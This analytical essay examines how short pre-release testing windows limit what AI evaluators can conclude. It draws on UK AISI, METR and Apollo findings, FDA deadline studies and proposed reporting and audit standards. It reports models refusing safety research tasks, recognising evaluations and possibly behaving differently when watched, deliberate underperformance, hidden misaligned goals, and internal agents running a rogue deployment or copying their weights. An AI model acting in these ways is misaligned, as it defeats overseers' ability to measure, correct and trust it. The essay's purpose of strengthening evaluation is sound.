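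### The case for reporting a hurried result

One view is that a short test still provides evidence and is better than no test. The formula supports this, because any s above zero lowers the probability after a clean result. A test that does find something may also stop a dangerous release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* mostly argues for testing earlier in development. It accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a model's API for cybercrime, but calls such testing insufficient on its own.

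In three working days, UK AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if its developer used it internally, which depends on the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. According to Anthropic's system card, the institute found no sabotage on its tasks. The model refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. When shown two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it answered correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor.

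Only the absence of sabotage is a clean result. The other findings are measured differences between models, which would be useful even if the sabotage test had been very weak. The institute acknowledged that it had tried only a few scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. Anthropic considered the findings largely consistent with its own analysis.

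A critic could reply that weak evidence does harm if it tips a decision. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the chance that it has crossed the biology threshold is below 5%. Before testing, that chance is 10%, so the developer waits. If s is 60%, a clean result lowers the chance to 4%, and the developer releases the model. But if set-up took two days of the testing window, s was only 41%, the chance is really 6%, and the developer should have kept waiting. The decision depends on which value of s is right, and no evaluator can estimate s that precisely.

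This is a good reason to try several values of s before acting on a clean result. If a plausible lower value would reverse the decision, the test hasn't settled the question, and the developer can extend the window or add safeguards. The test is still worth running, because without it the developer would know even less and might release on schedule anyway.

A short test is better than none, but that is also a low standard when the alternative is a longer test. With a twenty-day window, biology's best share was 7.9 days, and a clean result from that would leave about 2%, half of what the ten-day window leaves. A developer that offers three days should have to explain why it didn't offer twenty.

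The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments may help to build confidence in safety claims, and that they complement a company's internal processes without replacing them. It also says that confidence grows when several independent groups reach similar conclusions by different methods. On the invented team's figures, if a second group also has a 60% chance of finding the biology capability, and its misses are unrelated to the team's, two clean results leave a 1.7% chance that the model has the capability. That is a larger improvement than most teams could get from a few extra days with the same tests. If the second group uses the same questions and scaffold, though, the improvement could be close to nothing.

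### The case for narrow claims

Other evaluators publish a clean result but claim only what the test could show. For example, METR's 38 tasks failed to put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities. In its summary, METR described the evaluation as preliminary and concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects that last several weeks.

The word "fully" allows for a model that does most of the work while people do the rest, and "reliably" allows for one that sometimes succeeds. Because the claim is about projects lasting several weeks, it also leaves out those that take a few days. METR could defend this claim with the errors it had seen, such as the model misreading nuanced instructions, but those errors would have been poor evidence that the model couldn't speed up AI research.

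A narrow claim also makes it easier to see which other claims a safety argument needs. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 separates its claims in this way, and METR (2026) quotes the main ones in its review. One is that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Another is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment. A third is that, because of limits on its reasoning and planning, the model would have great difficulty taking ambitious harmful actions while Anthropic's monitoring and security are in place.

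The claim about hiding goals is a claim that s is high. Many evaluation reports leave it out and conclude from "we found nothing" that "the risk is low". Once a developer has written the claim down, a reviewer can ask for the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common reasoning flaws that reviewers look for. Failing to find a capability is some evidence that the model lacks it if s is above zero, but the mistake is to reason as if s were close to 1.

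The testers' level of access to the model should also limit what they claim from a clean result. Charnock and colleagues match levels of access to purposes. In their scheme, querying the model with minimal information about it supports basic assurance, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. They suggest much deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation's results. A team that had only API access for ten days should be reluctant to let a release depend on its clean result alone.

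The developer has to release the whole model or hold it back, and a narrow claim, such as one about multi-week research projects, covers only a small part of what could go wrong. The evaluator wouldn't add any evidence by wording the claim more broadly. Someone still has to combine the narrow claims into a decision and state the assumptions they made in doing so. The developer is usually best placed to do this because it has seen all the results.

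A harder worry to answer is that qualifications disappear when other people quote the result. A journalist or a sales team may shorten METR's sentence to "METR found no serious risk". Evaluators can make this less likely by stating the limits in the same sentence as the claim, as METR did, because limits in a separate paragraph are much easier to leave out.

### The case for giving no assurance

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, although it found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. It had received its first checkpoint less than two weeks before the launch, and according to miclchen it has indicated that its actual testing window was even shorter. During the tests, the model often mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take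 significant time to develop. In a statement it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Apollo's reasoning fits the formula. A deceptive model that recognises the test may look as well behaved as a model that really is, in which case s is close to zero and the clean result leaves p almost unchanged. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued more generally that a deceptive model with this awareness could appear benign in evaluations and behave differently after deployment, and that outside evaluators need deeper access to address this.

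The wider argument for withholding assurance is that readers will overvalue it. A sentence in a system card saying that a respected group found nothing may influence customers and officials who will never ask how many days the group had. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and contends that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities within the current paradigm, and that society shouldn't rely on them as its main way of ensuring that AI is safe. Even a weaker version of this argument is a problem for a short test, which has the least time to rule out that better elicitation would reveal more capability.

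METR has similar worries about what readers will infer from its independence. It welcomed its arrangement with OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol as a way to try out third-party evaluation. But OpenAI could have blocked some of the conclusions, so METR warned readers not to see the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on METR to provide.

A developer's right to block findings weakens a clean report even if the evaluator is completely honest. Suppose a developer would remove a quarter of alarming findings from reports before publication. If the invented team has a 60% chance of finding the biology capability, its readers have only a 45% chance of hearing about it. After a published clean result, readers would still see about a 6% chance that the model has the capability, compared with 4% for the team itself. METR's account gives no reason to think OpenAI did this,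 but readers who can't check the terms of a contract might reasonably allow for it.

Withholding assessments also has drawbacks. If evaluators published only alarming results, readers would soon treat silence as a clean result, without any of the caveats. Apollo avoided this by publishing its reasons for withholding an assessment along with its preliminary observations, so readers lost none of the evidence. Developers might also come to prefer evaluators who always deliver an assessment. Anthropic printed Apollo's statement and expressed continued interest in working with Apollo, but one developer's response doesn't show how the industry would react if refusals became common.

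Apollo's argument also applies less directly to capability tests. Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave, and a model that recognises the test can behave well for its duration. To make a capability test understate its ability, it would have to fail on purpose at tasks it can do. Anthropic looked for this by suppressing patterns in Opus 4.6's internal activity that were linked to evaluation awareness and to refusal. Scores on two sets of practical biology questions didn't change significantly. In behavioural audits, suppressing one of the awareness patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. At least for that model, awareness of being tested seems to have distorted behaviour more than capability scores.

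Anthropic had another model grade a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit cases of deliberate underperformance, but acknowledged that a check like this could easily miss sufficiently subtle ones.

Some capability results deserve Apollo's treatment. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions rarely enough to get through pre-release testing and still succeed after deployment. It found the model "clearly under-elicited" on this test, enough to undermine confidence in the results, and had no replacement ready. If a low score mostly reflects poor elicitation, reporting it as reassurance would mislead people.

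For most short capability tests, a narrow claim seems better than a general assurance or no assessment. The team usually knows enough to argue that s is well above zero, for example because its set-up worked on tasks of known difficulty and earlier models with similar capabilities had triggered the test. If it can't, it should publish its observations and its reasons for drawing no conclusion, as Apollo did.

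### Drugs approved just before a deadline

No dataset compares AI models that had hurried evaluations with models that had unhurried ones. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. A law passed that year let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in exchange the FDA committed to deadlines for its reviews.

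Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that compared drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with other drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later withdrew it or gave it a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind. They originally found such problems in 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but maintained that the study's conclusions were still right and that the FDA's own records had also missed many.

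The correction cut the ratio between the groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. It could change the ratio this much because the corrected percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Carpenter returned to the question with three new co-authors and a longer sample (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest this may be because the deadlines cut short the last stage of the review, when officials deliberate and decide how to warn doctors and patients about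 a drug's risks.

Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study in a letter to the journal, disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment he wrote with Schick and Lanthier. They argue that the 2012 analysis leaves out obvious confounding variables and uses data with several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added plausible confounders, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. A confounder here would be anything that both delays a review and makes a drug riskier. For example, a drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline.

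Evidence from a different kind of deadline gives some support to Carpenter's side. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the most rushed approvals. These dates are unrelated to the FDA's statutory deadlines, so an error in Carpenter's data couldn't have produced the result. Together, the studies make it fairly plausible that rushing the end of a drug review lets more safety problems through, but the dispute over the FDA deadlines remains open.

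Some of this probably applies to AI evaluation. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the penalty is quick, whereas the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. Delaying a launch also hurts an AI developer immediately, while a capability that its evaluators missed may not come to light for months. The suggested mechanism has a parallel in AI testing too. Transcript review and the write-up come at the end of a testing window, as warnings and labels come at the end of a drug review, so they lose time when earlier work overruns.

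The drug-approval figures don't imply that a rushed AI evaluation misses three times as many dangers. FDA reviewers had six months for priority drugs and ten for most others, and they were reviewing clinical trials that the companies had already finished. AI evaluators have days and have to run the tests themselves. The drug studies also compare approvals made close to a deadline with approvals made at other times, so they don't show what happens when the whole review gets shorter. Nearly every pre-release AI evaluation ends at its deadline, so there is no unhurried group for comparison.

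### What the report should state

Readers can judge a clean result only if they know how hard the team tried to elicit the capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires at minimum a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation. The standard also covers tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning, token limits and whether the score is the best of several attempts. Its stated reason is that outsiders struggle to verify that a team has drawn out everything a model can do, so they need enough detail to judge for themselves. Teams can report details shared by several tests once, as a standard condition, which saves some writing in the last days of the testing window.

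A short test needs a few more disclosures, because the deadline affects the result in ways that a list of methods wouldn't show. The invented team's cyber section might include these entries, again with illustrative figures:

| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Days of access | Ten working days, of which four went to elicitation and full runs across all threats |
| Checkpoint | Forty runs on an early checkpoint and twenty on the final one |
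| Effort spent | 0.8 of a day of elicitation; up to 50 million tokens per run; one scaffold |
| Tests dropped | No simulation of a defended company network; no persuasion tests |
| Whether scores were still rising | Yes; the last changes to the prompts raised the practice score from 30% to 36% |
| What would have changed the conclusion | One success without cheating on any task just above the threshold |

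These entries can change how a reader interprets the same clean result. The team's 28 attempts just above the threshold on the early checkpoint all failed, so the highest plausible success rate is about 10%. Only 12 runs on the final checkpoint were at that level, and 12 failures alone give an upper bound of 22%. A reader who doubts that the early checkpoint resembles the released model should use the higher figure. The rising practice score is a reason to expect that an attacker with more time would do better than either bound suggests.

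The report should also state how many transcripts people read, any developer assurances it relies on, and who had the right to change or block the text. The team can add its own rough range for s, labelled as a judgement, so that readers who disagree about p can do the calculation themselves.

Before the full runs begin, the team should write the entry on what would have changed the conclusion. If it waits, it may be tempted to explain away an awkward success by the model on the last afternoon as a fluke or a flaw in the task. Writing the entry early can also show that a test isn't worth running. If the team can't name any result that would lead it to report a dangerous capability, s is zero, and it should spend those hours on another test.

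## Work to do before access begins and after release

Weeks before it sees the model, a team can decide what would change its conclusion and do much of its other work. The invented team set aside two of its ten days for access, set-up and checking that its tests run. If good preparation cuts that to one day, the team gains a day of testing without asking the developer for a delay. On the earlier illustrative figures, an extra day averts about 0.8 units of expected loss.

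### What a team can prepare without the model

Hard tasks need the longest lead time. UK AISI spent five months on its hardest simulated network, and models keep improving while evaluators build. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 2.6 times in five months. If the longest time horizon is 27 hours today, it will be about 71 hours by then. A team that wants tasks twice as long as the time horizon therefore has to build tasks of about 140 hours, rather than the 54 hours that would be enough today. METR's figure comes from software tasks, so it is only a rough guide for cyber or biology. A statement in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to build benchmarks fast enough.

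Human baselines also take weeks. On the earlier figures, each 27-hour task needs 162 hours of paid work. Five people working full-time could time ten such tasks in about eight weeks. Ten 140-hour tasks would need 8,400 hours, so a team may have to settle for expert estimates on its longest tasks.

The team should then rehearse the whole evaluation on an older model, from the first request to the draft report, with the same staff and machines. This exposes tasks that are broken for any model and shows how long it takes to read a transcript. If the team misses a dangerous capability that others have already found in the older model, the detection probability is lower than the team thought, and there is still time to find out why. A rehearsal can't reveal problems specific to the new model, such as a changed interface, so some checks have to wait until the first day of access.

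Contracts also take a long time to negotiate. They have to settle which checkpoints the team gets, how many requests it can send, whether it sees the model's reasoning, and who can change the report. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating a four-company assessment published in May 2026, and that kind of work takes too long to leave until the testing window opens. It is especially worth asking for the right METR had in its most recent work at Anthropic, to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

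Developers also have to trust the evaluator with an unreleased model. METR (2026) assigns each model an animal codename, lets only the researchers on that evaluation see its outputs, and gives them a secret copy of the code they use. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations. Evaluators attract attackers. In March 2026 someone stole a METR key for accessing public models and ran up substantial charges, and in May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

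### Deciding in advance what triggers a deeper test

The team should also write down which early results lead to which further tests. Otherwise it will spend part of the window arguing about them, with the release date in everyone's mind. The invented team might use these rules, with illustrative numbers:

| Early result | What the team does next |
|---|---|
| One success without cheating on a cyber task just above the threshold | A second person reads the transcript that day and the team repeats the run; if the result holds, the remaining cyber runs go to more severe tasks |
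| Nine or more successes in 20 AI research runs, on tasks the previous model solved 30% of the time | Keep both days for AI research and run the longest tasks |
| Eight or fewer successes in those runs | Move the remaining 1.5 days to cyber and biology |
| Specialists find that the model has lost a weakness that limited its predecessor in biology | Give biology more time when the team reallocates its days |
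| Refusals or tool errors end more than a quarter of the runs for one threat | Spend half a day on repairs before any more full runs |

The AI research rule assumes that the previous model was well below the threshold. Its cut-off of nine successes in 20 independent runs balances false alarms against missed improvements. If the new model's success rate is still 30%, it will reach the cut-off about 11% of the time, and the team will keep days on AI research that it could have moved to other threats. If the rate has doubled to 60%, the team will miss the change about 6% of the time. A cut-off of ten would lower the false alarm rate to 5% but raise the miss rate to 13%. A false alarm only takes a day and a half from testing the other threats, so nine seems the better choice.

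### The ten-day schedule

This schedule uses the plan that gives cyber and biology four days each and AI research two. Those days include each threat's share of set-up, scoring and writing up.

| Day | Staff | Machines overnight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the checkpoint and access; run set-up checks and screening tests | 20 AI research runs with the rehearsed set-up |
| 2 | Score the overnight runs; repair refusals and tool errors | Practice tasks, to test the repairs |
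| 3 | Finish elicitation; fix the set-up by evening | First 20 cyber runs |
| 4 | Read the cyber runs; reallocate time at noon; start the biology tests | Second 20 cyber runs |
| 5 | Finish the biology tests; start no new experiments after today | Whatever the team chose at noon on day 4 |
| 6 | Reserve for reruns | Reruns, if needed |
| 7–8 | Score results and read transcripts | None |
| 9 | Write up | None |
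| 10 | Developer review | None |

The AI research runs go first because their results could lead to the largest reallocation of time. They also need no staff overnight, and if a fault spoils them, the team can repeat them on the second night. By noon on day 4, the team also has results from the first cyber batch and still has two nights of machine time to reassign. If it waited until day 6 to reallocate, it could make little use of the results.

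The rehearsal saved a day, so the team holds day 6 in reserve. If the final checkpoint has only just arrived, the team uses the day to compare it with the earlier one. Otherwise it repeats any batch that a fault has spoiled. Losing the second cyber batch would leave 12 runs just above the threshold instead of 28, and the chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fall from 76% to 46%. If nothing needs repeating, the team can do 16 more runs at that level, which raises the chance to about 90%.

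New experiments are banned after day 5 because nobody would have time to debug a test first run on day 6, and it would take hours away from reading transcripts. The ban will be unpopular, since people have their best ideas once they have seen the results, but the team can list those ideas and test them after release.

### If the window shrinks to three days

If the team has three days, it should drop whole threat areas before it drops checks. Persuasion already gets no time, so the team should next cut AI research, except for questions to the developer, and reduce biology to a short set of questions that specialists can grade in half a day. It should then drop elicitation beyond quick fixes, any second scaffold, and simulations that run for days.

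| Day | Staff | Machines overnight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check access and set-up; repair refusals and tool errors | First 20 cyber runs |
| 2 | Read the cyber runs; grade the biology answers; start no new experiments after today | Second 20 cyber runs |
| 3 | Read every success and a sample of failures; complete a report drafted in advance | None |

The team still checks its set-up on tasks of known difficulty, reads every successful run and lists what it didn't test. Its contract should schedule the developer's review after the delivery date or limit the review to a few hours, since a full day would take up a third of the window.

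This version keeps all 28 cyber runs just above the threshold by running them overnight, but it drops the elicitation. If two days of elicitation would have doubled the model's success rate from 2.5% to 5%, skipping it lowers the chance of at least one success from 76% to 51%. Someone who looked only at the number of runs would think the three-day test was as good as the ten-day one.

### Testing after release

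Once a model is public, anyone can test it, but usually only with its safeguards on. Under retained access, the developer lets the evaluator keep its pre-release access, including any helpful-only version. The invented team's clean result for biology leaves about a 4% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Using retained access to spend ten more days on biology alone would lower that to about 0.6%, assuming the same detection curve and a set-up that can reveal the capability.

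A staged release limits the harm while that work goes on. The developer first offers the model to a small group of vetted customers, then to everyone. If the biology capability exists and evaluators find it in the ten extra days, they find it after 3.4 working days on average. In a full release, every customer has access to the model during that time. If only a tenth of them have access, exposure is about a tenth as large, and probably smaller still if the vetting keeps attackers out.

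Before release, the evaluator and the developer need to agree on how to respond to later findings. Otherwise, the developer decides how to respond when customers already depend on the model. The agreement should state who will be told about a finding and how soon, whether the developer will tighten a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model, and when the evaluator may go public if nothing happens. It should also cover late publication, since results can come out after launch even when testing finished before it, as happened with UK AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

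A clean result from an earlier evaluation also needs an expiry rule. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. New releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, with automated monitoring for changes in between.

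Once a model's weights are released, they can't be recalled, so an agreement to restrict or withdraw the model after later tests has no effect. A hosted model can be withdrawn, but that doesn't reverse an attack that has already happened or delete the exploit code and laboratory instructions that users have saved. A promise of further testing is therefore a poor reason to shorten a pre-release test for biology, and it is no reason at all if the weights will be released.

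### Assessments that are not tied to a release

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that some of the harm can also come before release. Thieves could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. Employees could misuse a model that nobody outside knows about, and AI agents with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company. METR recommended that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also called for better forecasts of future models' capabilities and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

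The deadline for a test depends on the threat model. A criminal group that wants to attack a hospital gets the model when the developer releases it, unless the group steals it first, so the release date is a reasonable deadline for that test. For automated AI research, or a model that escapes its developer's control, the danger starts when the company's own staff begin using the model, so a test in the last two weeks before release may be months late.

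METR has since carried out assessments that follow this reasoning. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used the models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the companies' internal agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing, and that they had a motive for doing so. The companies also received private reports.

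In October 2026, METR proposed that developers work with it to produce and publish evidence on three subjects. The first is alignment, including whether training may be suppressing signs of misbehaviour worse than the company's known incidents. The second is control, or whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected. The third is how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside the company.

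METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, covered that last subject. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

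The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

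### Weighing the gains against the costs

Access to internal models changed the evidence on how fast Anthropic was progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace, but he considers that reading untenable when the internal models are included. METR also saw data on training methods, the use of computing power and the company's forecasts for a future model. METR had been asking a very similar question in September, but its ten days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 could not have provided any of this.

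Reviews based on company documents can also affect what a developer publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published both its original review and an updated one. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update anticipated.

The work takes a lot of staff time. METR spent about 27 person-weeks over its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff gave fifteen interviews, and also had to supply data and check the draft for confidential material. A large company can do this once or twice a year but not for every release, and METR doesn't have enough people to do it at every company.

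Confidentiality is a harder problem. Anthropic said it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to keep confidential information from helping rival developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. Anthropic's concern is legitimate, because evidence about how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, which could add to the risk. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

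Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against accepting too much of this. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside scientists should be able to judge the evidence for themselves, trusting evaluators only not to lie. Publication also lets companies learn from each other's safety work and makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly. The November assessment falls well short of Cotra's standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public gets a redacted version while boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. This would give the full evidence to people who can act on it, though not to outside scientists.

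Working inside a company may also make evaluators less independent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement.

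METR's record is some evidence of its independence. It takes no payment for the work, and it published the view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed one of its own early-warning thresholds, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to do. But this record can't resolve the concern about a developer's authority over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review but made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions. Readers know this only because the review was published. If a developer vetoes a review and the evaluator can't disclose the veto, nobody outside learns that the review existed.

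For AI research and loss of control, the benefits seem to outweigh these drawbacks, because the evidence is inside the company and testers can't get it in a short test. For cyber and biology, a new model can make a three-month-old assessment obsolete, so short pre-release tests are still necessary. If the invented team had a recent assessment of the developer's internal AI research, it could rely on that for the general picture and use its two days to check whether the new model is much more capable.

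### How much assurance each kind of work provides

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. Higher levels involve deeper access and fewer untested assumptions.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavier reliance on information from the company and a focus on particular systems | Baseline for frontier AI generally |
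| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible; research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; research and pilots |

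A ten-day test through an API would reach AAL-1 at most. METR's November assessment has several features of AAL-2, including internal data and staff interviews, but it covered only one kind of risk at one company. The paper recommends that audits also cover security, governance and misuse. It came out ten months before METR's assessment and doesn't assign it an AAL.

The levels are useful because they distinguish how hard the evaluators looked from how much they took on trust, which the phrase "externally tested" does not. They don't ensure that evaluators are independent. For that, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Several of these researchers work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have some interest in demand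 for audits, though they acknowledge the limits of their scheme. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable, so no outside evaluator can yet rule out that a developer has deceived it about something important.
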